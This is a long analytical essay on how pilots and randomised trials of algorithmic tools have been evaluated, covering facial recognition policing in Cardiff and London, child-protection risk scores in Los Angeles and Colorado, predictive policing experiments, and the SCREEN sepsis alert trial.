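The model itself was accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), a related Thai study, reported a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%. A silent trial could have counted the rejected images and perhaps the failed uploads, but it could not have revealed the unnecessary trips, because it would not have sent patients on any. The researchers learned about the trips and the nurses' reluctance by visiting clinics and talking to staff. They then changed the rules so that specialists would review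 ungradable images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

### Counting facial recognition errors

Police trials of live facial recognition exposed people to more serious errors and led to a long dispute about how to count them. In June 2017, South Wales Police used the technology in Cardiff around the Champions League football final. It produced 2,470 alerts, of which 2,297 were wrong.

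London's Metropolitan Police held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Researchers from the University of Essex observed the last six and described them in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). They could confirm only eight of the 42 matches they analysed as correct (19%). The force preferred to divide its false alerts by all the faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about 0.1%.

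| Use | Alerts | Wrong or unconfirmed | As a share of alerts | As a share of faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, 2017 | 2,470 | 2,297 | 93% | About 1.4% |
| London, six trials, 2018–19 | 42 | 34 | 81% | About 0.1% (the Met's figure for false alerts) |
| London, year to September 2025 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.0003% |

The Cardiff percentage in the last column is calculated as if each of roughly 170,000 visitors passed a camera once. The figures in the 2025 row come from the Met's own annual report, which gives a count of about 3.1 million faces.

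Both ways of counting are legitimate. A shopper deciding whether to worry about the cameras needs the share of passers-by who trigger a false alert, while an officer about to stop someone needs the share of alerts that are wrong. The first figure looks small in almost any deployment because very few passers-by are on the watchlist, so it is a poor measure of whether the software works. Neither figure measures how many wanted people walked past without an alert. To estimate that, the Met had to load volunteers' photographs into the system and send the volunteers past the cameras.

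The London trials also tested the officers who checked the matches. They rejected 16 of the 42 matches as not credible and accepted 26. Four of those people disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Fourteen were the wrong person, so nearly two thirds of the stops were mistakes even after human review had removed some errors. Fussey and Murray thought officers tended to presume they should intervene. They also found that some watchlist entries were out of date, so even a correct match could lead to a stop over a matter the courts had already dealt with.

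The Met announced regular use in January 2020 and began the following month in Stratford, east London. The software has improved a great deal since the trials, as the 2025 figures show, but unequal error is still hard to rule out. Eight of the ten false alerts in 2025 were for Black people. Ten cases are too few to establish a bias, and the cameras do not record the ethnicity of everyone who passes, so nobody can calculate a false alert rate for each group from street use alone. A controlled test by the National Physical Laboratory in 2023 found no significant difference between ethnic groups at a match threshold of 0.6, but more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds. The threshold police choose can therefore affect fairness as well as the number of alerts.

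### The courts and the London expansion

The South Wales trials also led to a court case. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whose face the cameras had probably scanned, challenged the police, and the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020. It found that the force had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place cameras, and that its data protection assessment was deficient. It also held that the force, which had by then used the software live for more than three years, had not done enough to check whether it was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased.

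The Met won a similar case on 21 April 2026. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* reports that the system mistook Thompson for his brother, who was on a watchlist, and that police threatened to arrest Thompson when he would not give his fingerprints.

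They argued that the Met's September 2024 policy still gave officers too much discretion over where, when and against whom to use the cameras. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that the court rejected this argument and found the policy compatible with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. The court also said the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*.

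The ruling is about whether the written policy was clear enough, so it offers little evidence on how often the cameras make mistakes or whether they reduce crime. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that the challenge was framed so narrowly that significant questions were left unanswered. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal would follow.

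The Met has run another pilot in the south London borough of Croydon, with cameras mounted on lampposts and similar structures. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras over six months and police made 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. One was of a registered sex offender who later received a two-year prison sentence.

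The arrests are a benefit if police would not otherwise have found those people, but an arrest count can't show whether that is true, or whether the same officers would have made more arrests doing other work. A comparison with similar streets, or with randomly chosen days when the cameras were off, would have helped. In June 2026 the Met announced that it would extend the cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of the year. IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation* (2026) reported in September that legislation was still pending. Permanent cameras are due on Oxford Street in December, according to *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) in Crow's Nest, a newsletter on surveillance.

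### Los Angeles County's risk stratification pilot

Los Angeles County's child-protection department, which had abandoned the AURA score, kept the comparison that Amsterdam and Croydon lacked. In August 2021 it began using a new model in three offices, Belvedere, Lancaster and Santa Fe Springs. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, by Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, describes a score that uses 292 facts from child-protection records to predict whether a child will enter foster care within two years of a report.

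The model scores cases only after hotline staff have decided to investigate. If a case is in the top 10% for risk and involves a child aged ten or under, supervisors see a label recommending "enhanced support". They might then consult a manager sooner or arrange help from a community organisation. The label doesn't require any particular decision, and supervisors don't see the risk score.

The model had an AUROC of 0.83 on past cases. *Methodology Addendum* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes this as classifying 83% of test cases correctly, but the AUROC measures only how well the scores rank children.

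The developers considered the model fair because flagged children later entered care at similar rates in each large ethnic group: 58% of Black, 56% of Hispanic and 53% of White children. The other rates in the table below come from the developers' test results or are calculated from them.

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered foster care within two years | 19.7% | 13.3% | 12.9% |
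| Flagged | 16.4% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| False discovery rate | 42% | 44% | 47% |
| False positive share | 6.9% | 3.9% | 4.7% |

This model would look biased by Amsterdam's chosen measure, because Black children were about one and a half times as likely as White children to be flagged and then not enter care. How much that matters depends on what happens after a flag. A false positive may help a family if it brings useful support, but parents who experience the extra attention as surveillance will see it as a burden.

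During the pilot, the department calculated scores for the whole county but showed the label only in the three offices. This let evaluators compare flagged families whose supervisors saw the label with flagged families whose supervisors did not. Los Angeles County DCFS published results for the first 11 months.

| Flagged children | Pilot offices | Other offices | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency substantiated the allegation | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.38 |
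| Entered foster care | 21.0% | 23.3% | 0.08 |
| New report after the investigation | 17.7% | 22.2% | 0.004 |

These figures show no sign that the label led social workers to remove more children, which had been the main fear. Among children without a flag, the rate of new reports was almost the same in the pilot offices (10.4%) as elsewhere (10.1%), so it is less likely that the three offices just had fewer repeat reports overall.

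The department also compared the pilot offices with other offices on three outcomes for each of four groups (infants, and Hispanic, Black and White children). Two of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant, both for the rate of opening new cases. The rate was lower in the pilot offices for Hispanic children but much higher for White children (48.6% compared with 34.7%). With 12 comparisons, one such result could easily be chance, and the White group had only 369 children, so the department would have needed to keep monitoring the rates before drawing a conclusion.

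The county later reported a more dramatic benefit. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues write that deaths and near-deaths among flagged cases were 23% less frequent in the pilot offices than in others, a statistically significant difference. Their addendum doesn't give the number of deaths or near-deaths. The county chose the three pilot offices partly for their location and involvement in other projects, not at random. A new manager in one office or a better charity nearby could have affected the result. Four of the model's developers wrote the addendum, although the research firm Mathematica had gathered staff feedback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had independently checked the model's accuracy by race.

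Staff feedback revealed smaller problems. One person wanted a notification because they forgot to check for flagged cases, and another complained about having to answer questions about a single case twice a week. Critics objected to the launch itself. KION reports that California had abandoned a statewide model in 2019 after examining its possible effects on racial equity. The advocacy group NCCPR (2022) accused Los Angeles of launching its own model without giving the community a say. The department's records list a community town hall in June 2021, two months before the launch, which suggests that the dispute is partly about what counts as having a say.

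Los Angeles County DCFS announced in *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) that it would adopt the tool permanently. It added three offices in June 2025 and most of the rest in 2026, with West Los Angeles last. Once every office shows the label, no hidden flags will remain for comparison.

Since July 2025, three offices have also used the model to find low-risk reports that they might close without an investigation. Over five months it flagged 378 of their 2,005 cases for this kind of review. Staff in all three offices said that it sometimes flagged neglect reports even though the hotline's notes described circumstances that clearly needed investigation. These reports typically involved families with little recorded history, where selective labels would lead one to expect such errors.

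The evidence from the first pilot doesn't carry over to the second use, because a wrong flag for closing a case could leave a child in danger, while a wrong flag for extra support takes up some of a supervisor's time. The department planned three months of monitoring from May 2026 to inform decisions about expanding the reviews, but a fourth office had already started in February and it had broadened the criteria in April.

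### What makes a pilot informative

The Los Angeles results were useful mainly because the agency kept some cases for comparison. Where splitting the cases in half is impractical, caseworkers could screen a random tenth of applications without seeing the scores, and the agency could compare their choices with the model's. A sample that small would be enough to detect a large rise in investigations, but probably not to compare groups.

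Comparing groups takes far more cases than managers tend to expect. If Smart Check wrongly flagged 10% of men, the city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a 22% relative gap. The pilot had a quarter of that total. At roughly 400 applications a month, collecting the rest would have taken another 12 months, the same length as the extension de Koning wanted. Before a pilot, an agency should do this calculation and name the groups it will compare. Amsterdam focused on nationality and so missed the problem with parents.

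An outside evaluator is valuable mainly for choosing what to count. The Essex researchers followed each match through to the stop, which gave a very different impression from the Met's error rate. An evaluator needs access to the work and the data to do this. Amsterdam was unusually open, and ran tests for Lighthouse Reports on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. Even so, it couldn't reproduce how it had split cases into training and test sets, so some of its original results couldn't be checked. Saving the exact data and model version at each stage would have avoided this.

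A set end date leads to a decision only if someone has agreed what result would justify expansion. Smart Check had to be fair and to detect better than caseworkers did, and when the pilot ended the city could not show that it had met the fairness test. The Croydon pilot also ended after six months, with a count of arrests but no published threshold for failure. In Los Angeles the pilot was in its fourth year when the department made the tool permanent. A long pilot does make rare harms such as child deaths easier to detect, so a fixed end date may need to allow one extension, for a stated purpose and with the comparison still in place.

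## Randomised trials in child protection and policing

Los Angeles County chose its three pilot offices itself, so their good results may be partly due to the offices rather than the risk label. A large county in Colorado avoided this problem by randomly selecting which families' reports staff would discuss with a score visible. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

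### How the Colorado trial worked

Three or four teams of about six social workers meet in the county each weekday morning to review the latest calls to the child-abuse hotline. They decide whether to send an investigator for each call, and do so in about 30% of cases. Many of the other families never learn that anyone reported them.

The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, 15 means 14%, and 20 means 48%. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with the agency, which the workers could already look up. The tool does not use the new allegation. Its AUROC was 0.76.

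A team member read the report aloud and then opened the tool. For about half the families, the tool showed a score for each child and displayed the highest score most prominently. It showed no scores for the other families. The team then discussed the case until everyone agreed. Managers encouraged staff to look at the score but did not require it, and the notes include a score in 73% of the cases where one was available. Actual use was probably higher, since note-takers could forget to record the score.

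The trial randomised households, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. During the trial, 42% of the children were reported again. If each report had been randomised separately, many of these children in the comparison group would have received a score.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. This largely avoids the problem of selective labels, because a hospital records a child's broken arm whether or not a social worker visited the home. They excluded the first 30 days after a child's first report in the trial, because an investigator might send the child to a doctor for an old, untreated problem in that period, which would make investigated children look worse off.

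### Effects on children's health

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Drugs or alcohol | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Diagnosed maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

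Injury visits fell by 21%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The paper's abstract gives a fall of 29%, which appears to come from a narrower analysis of children reported in the trial's first year. None of the six results is statistically significant at the 5% level. All six are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but less so than if they were independent, because one visit can count towards several results.

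To get a single answer, Grimon and Mills combined the six into a harm index. If y is a child's number of visits of type k, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of that number among children without the score, the index is

H = (1/6) × Σ (y_k − m_k) / s_k

rescaled so that the comparison group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each type of visit has equal weight, so one visit with a rare diagnosis of maltreatment moves the index much more than one ordinary emergency visit.

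The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county took into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than the others. The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. They tried several other methods, and the p-value ranged from 0.045 to 0.10. When they counted each visit once, the total was 13% lower with the score (p = 0.10).

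The most striking result is a 60% fall in the share of children in the worst 1% of the index. That group contains only about 47 children across both arms, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. It is plausible that the tool prevented serious harm, but I would not make a stronger claim from these numbers alone.

### Decisions that did not follow the score

Neither more investigations nor a focus on high-scoring families explains why the children were healthier. The investigation rate was about 30% in both arms, and children with a score of 20 were hardly more likely to get a visit than children with a score of 1, whether or not the team could see the score.

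This may be partly because the law often determines whether a case is investigated based on the allegation. Also, 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, so another visit might have added little.

The teams seem to have changed which children they chose to investigate at any given score. Randomisation had made the two arms alike, so children whom the teams decided not to investigate should have fared equally well in both, unless the teams were choosing differently. In the arm with the score, these children had a harm index 0.06 lower, which suggests that teams were better at recognising who was safe to leave alone, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the score arm, compared with 6% in the other.

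The teams' notes may help explain why. Teams mentioned siblings or custody in 63% of cases when a score was available, compared with 59% when it was not, and also used more words about timing, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. They cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder to think about history.

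An earlier draft of the paper reported that the tool made workers slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That result disappeared once the researchers removed 544 children whose reports went to an overflow group that never opened the tool.

### Why no arm used the algorithm alone

A third arm, in which the score alone determined whether a family was investigated, would have shown what the workers contributed, but state law ruled it out. The law requires an investigation when a report clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and therefore a low score. It forbids one when the report does not describe abuse or neglect as the law defines them, even if the family has a long history.

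Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best result such an arm could have achieved. They ranked the children in the comparison group by score and supposed that the county had investigated only the top 30%. Where workers had made the same decision about a child, the outcome was already known. Where workers had investigated a child outside the top 30%, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have done just as well without a visit, which favours the algorithm. They tried a range of possible benefits from a visit for children in the top 30% whom workers had not investigated.

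Even on these generous terms, the algorithm alone did no better than workers who had the score. The two were about equal only if a visit did far more good than seems realistic, and the differences were within the margin of error. Following the algorithm alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. The score was designed to exclude the current allegation, so a model that used the hotline notes might produce a different result.

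### Investigations of Black children

The paper's main regression estimates that, among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated about 69% of Black children and 27% of others. Teams with the tool investigated about 32% and 30%. If these estimates are right, the score removed nearly all of the gap, presumably because workers could see that these families had little history.

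But only 170 of the children, or 3.6%, were Black, and splitting them by trial arm and score leaves as few as 23 in a group. The result also depends on dividing the scores at the median. The preregistered analysis used the full 1-to-20 score, and its effect fell short of statistical significance by about half an error margin.

When hospital records were also used to identify race, the effect again shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Across all scores, the investigation rate for Black children fell by 13 percentage points, with a margin of error of 21 points.

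The trial also could not establish that investigating fewer of these children was safe. Grimon and Mills found no sign of extra harm, but by the arithmetic for small groups given earlier, finding no harm among 25 children is compatible with a true rate of one in nine. The tool appeared to narrow health gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50% to 80%, but each of these estimates could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which was caused by a software error.

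### Other limits of the trial

The same workers handled both arms, so contamination could have biased the result in either direction. Workers may have asked better questions of the families without scores too, or saved their effort for the families with scores.

Grimon and Mills checked whether comparison families did worse on days when more of the other families had scores, and found no such pattern. But the check is not very sensitive, because its margin of error for a typical day-to-day difference is 0.04 standard deviations, almost as large as the main effect. It would also miss habits that built up over months.

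The randomisation also had faults. In the first months, the organisation running the tool accidentally overwrote some families' assignments, and the researchers had to exclude 238 children. The attempted fix introduced another error by assigning siblings with no mother on file separately. If any of them was assigned to the score group, they all were, so a group of three siblings had a one in eight chance of being in the comparison group instead of one in two. The analysis corrects for this by comparing these children only with others from sibling groups of the same size. Another 80 children moved from the comparison group to the score group partway through. Under the least favourable assumption about them, the p-value for the harm index rises to 0.10.

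All of this evidence comes from one county, which is richer and whiter than the country as a whole and investigates 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally. Its workers decide in groups and had helped to design the tool. An overworked screener deciding alone might rely on the score more heavily, or never look at it.

### Douglas County and Northampton County

Douglas, a smaller Colorado county, ran its own trial of a similar score. The developers' report, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019), says an independent randomised trial was already under way. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman led it. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial randomised teams by the day, so a family reported again could switch arms. If the odds were even each time, a family that had no score on its first report would have a 75% chance of getting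 one if it was reported twice more. The design suits studying how teams handle individual reports, but it leaves little power to detect later effects on children.

The effects on decisions were modest. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers who had the score became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

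Their own study helps explain why the change was so small. The county filmed team meetings soon after it introduced the tool, and the researchers analysed transcripts covering 207 reports, some with scores and some without. They found only two decisions that a high score had changed. In one, a team was about to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse, but saw a score of 16 and looked again at cuts that the child may have caused by scratching.

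Usually the score made no difference. Workers welcomed scores that matched their own judgement and gave little weight to those in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When workers disagreed with a score, they looked for reasons it was wrong. Often the reasons were good. For example, the tool had no information about the current injury, or the agency had already investigated the old allegations. But the researchers never saw a team question a score it agreed with, and a team that doubted only unwelcome scores could not use the tool to catch its own mistakes.

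When teams see the score may matter. Douglas County told its teams to look at it after their initial discussion, when they had mostly decided, while teams in the larger county saw it before deliberating. An early score can direct attention, but it can also anchor people to a wrong number. Neither trial tested the effect of timing, so an agency would do well to test it. The filmed workers also knew that researchers were watching, and some admitted that they had not read the training material.

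In a newer trial, workers responded to the score much more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records and decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

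A fall in later reports is weaker evidence that a child benefited than a fall in injuries. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour might have reported, so reports could fall even if the placement did not help the child. In the Colorado trial, repeat reports barely changed and did not track hospital visits. The three trials do not establish a general rule about whether workers will follow a score. That seems to depend on the decision and on when workers see the score.

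### Predictive patrols

Police experiments have randomised places and days instead of families. In 2012, police in Shreveport, Louisiana, randomly assigned three districts to use a statistical model that predicted which small blocks would see property crime in the coming month, and three to use conventional maps of past crime. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) found no statistically significant difference in property crime between the two groups after seven months.

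This is weak evidence that the predictions were useless. Six districts can be split into two groups of three in at most 20 ways, so even if every district with the model had done better than every district without it, luck alone would produce that result at least one time in 20. Commanders also stopped holding the regular meetings where they were supposed to agree on a common strategy, and each district followed its own. The trial therefore could not distinguish bad predictions from good ones that officers had used badly.

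The Los Angeles experiment randomly assigned the days on which officers in three police divisions received a map of 20 boxes, each 150 metres square, chosen by an algorithm. On the other days they received a map made by the department's crime analysts. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, report that in trials there and in Kent, England, the algorithm's boxes captured 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts' boxes. They also report that patrols following the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4% on average, while patrols following the analysts had no significant effect.

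The first finding is more reliable. The trial randomised which map officers received, but not how long they stayed in the boxes, and the 7.4% figure comes from the relationship between patrol time and crime. Officers may have had more time for the boxes on days that were quiet anyway. Two of the researchers, George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, co-founded PredPol, a company that sold this kind of software to police forces.

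*The Philadelphia Predictive Policing Experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) tested how police should respond to crime predictions by randomly assigning 20 police districts to four conditions. The first group carried on as usual, the second told officers about the predicted areas, the third also sent a dedicated marked car, and the fourth sent an unmarked car instead. The marked cars were associated with a 31% drop in property crime in the predicted areas, but the drop was not statistically significant. The other approaches produced no meaningful reduction, and none clearly reduced violent crime.

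The small size of the areas explains much of the uncertainty. If a set of squares would normally have ten burglaries over the trial, a 31% drop is about three burglaries, and the count would often vary that much by chance. The more precisely software predicts where crime will happen, the fewer crimes there are to count. Assigning a dedicated car at least made somebody responsible for going to the predicted area, whereas telling officers about the area at the start of a shift left them to decide how to respond.

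### Arrests by race in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days and analyst days in the Los Angeles experiment. It found no significant difference in each racial or ethnic group's share of arrests. Total arrests in each division were lower or unchanged on algorithm days. There were more arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, but not more in proportion to the crime there.

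The study compared two ways of targeting patrols, both based on past crime. If the analysts' maps already sent too many officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, an algorithm that did the same would appear no more biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine from their study whether the arrests were biased to begin with. Comparing each ethnic group's share of arrests can also miss a rise in the number of arrests. If arrests doubled for everyone in a mostly Latino neighbourhood, each group's share there would stay the same, but twice as many Latino residents would have been arrested. Arrest data also leave out people whom officers stopped, questioned and let go.

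The experiment concerned burglary and car crime, which victims usually report themselves. *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) simulated a similar algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. Those records depend far more on where officers look. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey estimates suggested that drug use was similar in both groups. The simulation involved no actual patrols, but it shows why a reassuring result for burglary does not extend to drugs.

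### Chicago's list of people

In 2013, Chicago's police began a pilot that scored people instead of places. Its Strategic Subject List named 426 people whom a model rated as most at risk of involvement in gun violence. The pilot was not randomised. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with others who had similar records and social ties, and looked for a change in the city's homicide trend.

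People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the city-wide trend showed no effect. They were, however, more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suggest that some used the list, which was meant to help prevent violence, to find suspects after a shooting.

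The study was not randomised, so the people on the list may have been more dangerous than their matches in ways that the records did not capture, and would then have had more arrests anyway. The police objected that the study covered an early version of the list, which they had since replaced. A random draw among the people with the highest scores would have cost little and dealt with the problem of unrecorded differences, but not with the police's objection.

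### Whether the trials could have found harm

The main outcome in the patrol experiments was crime, rather than stops, searches, injuries or complaints. A patrol strategy that cut burglary slightly but doubled the number of fruitless stops would therefore have looked like a success. Two people with a stake in the software later analysed arrests in the Los Angeles experiment.

The Colorado trial was better placed to detect harm, because hospital visits can rise as well as fall. The researchers had also planned from the start to compare effects by race, ethnicity and income. But critics most fear that these tools will lead agencies to take more children from their parents, and the trial was too small to show much about that. In the comparison group, 3.5% of children entered foster care. The estimated effect of the tool is compatible with anything from a fall of a third to a rise of almost half.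 The trial would have needed about 12,000 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.5% to 4.5%, and more after allowing for siblings.

The results also came too late to affect the rollout. The county gave every team the score for every family as soon as the trial ended in March 2022, but the analysis used hospital records through June. If the tool had been hurting children, the trial might well have shown it, but only after there was no longer a comparison group.

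## Stepped-wedge and staggered rollouts in hospitals

In a stepped-wedge trial, the comparison group shrinks with each step instead of disappearing all at once as it did in Colorado. The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia used this design to introduce a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. It found fewer deaths with the alert, but only after statistical adjustment, and more of several other bad outcomes.

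### The SCREEN trial

SCREEN tested a simple rule called qSOFA (quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), not machine learning. The rule uses a patient's breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. When at least two of the three were abnormal within 12 hours, a message popped up in the electronic record and on a device that the ward's charge nurse carried. The message included instructions for the nurse to notify a doctor and for the doctor to check for sepsis.

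*Statistical analysis plan for the Stepped-wedge Cluster Randomized trial* (Arabi, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. After a baseline period, another five randomly chosen wards switched to the alert every two months. On wards still waiting, the same rule ran in shadow mode, so the researchers knew which patients there would have set off an alert.

Along with the pop-up alert, each ward that switched got training sessions for staff and a live display that showed managers how quickly nurses and doctors acknowledged alerts, with targets of 15 and 30 minutes. The trial therefore measured the effect of all of these together, and a hospital that installed the alert alone might get a different result.

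Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024) published the results in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*. Of the 60,055 patients, 29,442 were on wards with the visible alert and 30,613 on wards without it. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The percentages and adjusted ratios below come from the trial summary by Critical Care Reviews, a website on intensive-care research. The raw ratios are calculated from the counts in that summary.

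| Outcome | Without alert | With alert | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.1% | 3.2% | 1.01 | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.8% | 2.9% | 1.06 | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Mechanical ventilation | 2.3% | 2.8% | 1.21 | 0.93 (0.84 to 1.03) |
| Intensive care | 5.1% | 6.0% | 1.18 | 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| Cardiac-arrest call | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.64 | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
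| New kidney replacement therapy | 3.6% | 4.5% | 1.24 | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.32 | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |
| New drug-resistant organism | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.91 | 0.88 (0.78 to 0.99) |

Kidney replacement therapy means dialysis or a similar treatment. *C. difficile* is a gut infection that often follows antibiotic use. The adjusted ratios are risk ratios for deaths and blood-pressure drugs and odds ratios for the other outcomes, but the two measures are almost the same for outcomes this rare.

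### How a difference of zero became a 15% reduction

The raw death rates differed by only 0.1 percentage points. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really*, a critical essay by a physician, argues that the trial should not change hospital practice. It converts that difference into one life saved per 1,000 patients screened, but the raw death rate was slightly higher among screened patients.

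An adjustment this large can be legitimate. On the trial's schedule, an average of 22% of wards had the alert during the first five periods and 78% during the last five. Suppose the pandemic raised the underlying death rate from 3.0% in the first half to 3.9% in the second, and the alert prevented 15% of deaths. Then 3.2% of unscreened patients and 3.1% of screened patients would have died, so the raw figures would show almost none of the benefit.

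The patients did change in this way. On admission, 11.8% of screened patients had a COVID-19 diagnosis, compared with 5.2% of unscreened patients, and 22.7% had a weakened immune system, compared with 15.8%. The accuracy of the 15% estimate depends on how well the model separated the alert's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

The usual stepped-wedge model estimates a separate fixed effect for each period. The SCREEN plan instead treats period and ward as random effects, and lists fixed effects for hospital and for COVID wards. A model pulls random effects towards the average, so part of a real time trend can remain in the comparison. This would understate the alert's benefit if deaths were rising, and exaggerate it if they were falling by the end.

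Arabi and colleagues also expected COVID wards to be over-represented among wards with the alert. If very few COVID wards were still waiting for it, it would have been hard to separate the alert's effect on those wards from the effect of COVID, and any harm from the alert could have been mistaken for harm from the pandemic. The researchers excluded wards during the months when they served as intensive care units, and planned to repeat the analysis without the COVID wards.

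Derek Angus, a senior editor at JAMA, which published the trial, said in JAMA Network's *Critical Care Clinical Trials Summary* that the researchers could not show any fall in deaths among patients whose alert fired. This is the most awkward finding, because the plan assumed that only these patients could benefit. In the records used for planning, they made up 18.3% of admissions and about 48% of deaths. If only they could benefit, their death rate would have had to fall by about 31% to reduce deaths overall by 15%. A fall of that size should have been easy to detect with the 9,693 such patients in the trial.

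Angus suggests that an alert makes staff more watchful with every patient, which is possible given the training and the targets. *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality*, a summary on the site HealthManagement, reports that deaths fell among patients both with and without a documented infection. But a general improvement unrelated to the alert would produce the same pattern.

Comparing only the patients with alerts is also imperfect, because the two groups may not have been equally ill. The rule flagged 14.6% of patients on wards with the visible alert and 17.6% on the other wards.

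The study also counted only deaths in hospital, so anyone who went home and died the following week counted as a survivor. The typical stay was slightly shorter with the alert, at 3.7 days against 3.9. That difference is probably too small to explain much, but counting all deaths within 90 days would have settled the matter. The alert may well have saved lives, but the narrow confidence interval makes the evidence look much more certain than it is.

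### Treatment harm, detection or the pandemic

Critics have long worried that sepsis alerts lead to overtreatment, and Sensible Medicine interprets the rises in cardiac-arrest calls, kidney replacement therapy and *C. difficile* as signs of it. Staff did treat patients more on wards where the alert was visible. Among patients whose alert fired, 14.4% on those wards received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% on the others, and 80.8% started a new antibiotic at some point during their stay, compared with 72.2%. Some antibiotics can damage the kidneys, and antibiotics make *C. difficile* more likely.

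This is a strained explanation for the kidney result. About 330 more patients received fluids and 370 more received antibiotics, while the adjusted rise in kidney replacement was a little over 200 patients. Even if nobody received both treatments, nearly a third of the extra patients treated would have to have needed kidney replacement as a result. Staff may also have treated patients without an alert more intensively, but the average number of days without antibiotics was almost the same in both groups.

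Some of the extra kidney replacement therapy could be due to patients who would otherwise have died living long enough to need dialysis. If the adjusted estimate of lives saved is right, the alert prevented roughly 140 to 170 deaths. Only some of those patients would have needed dialysis, so this too is at best a partial explanation.

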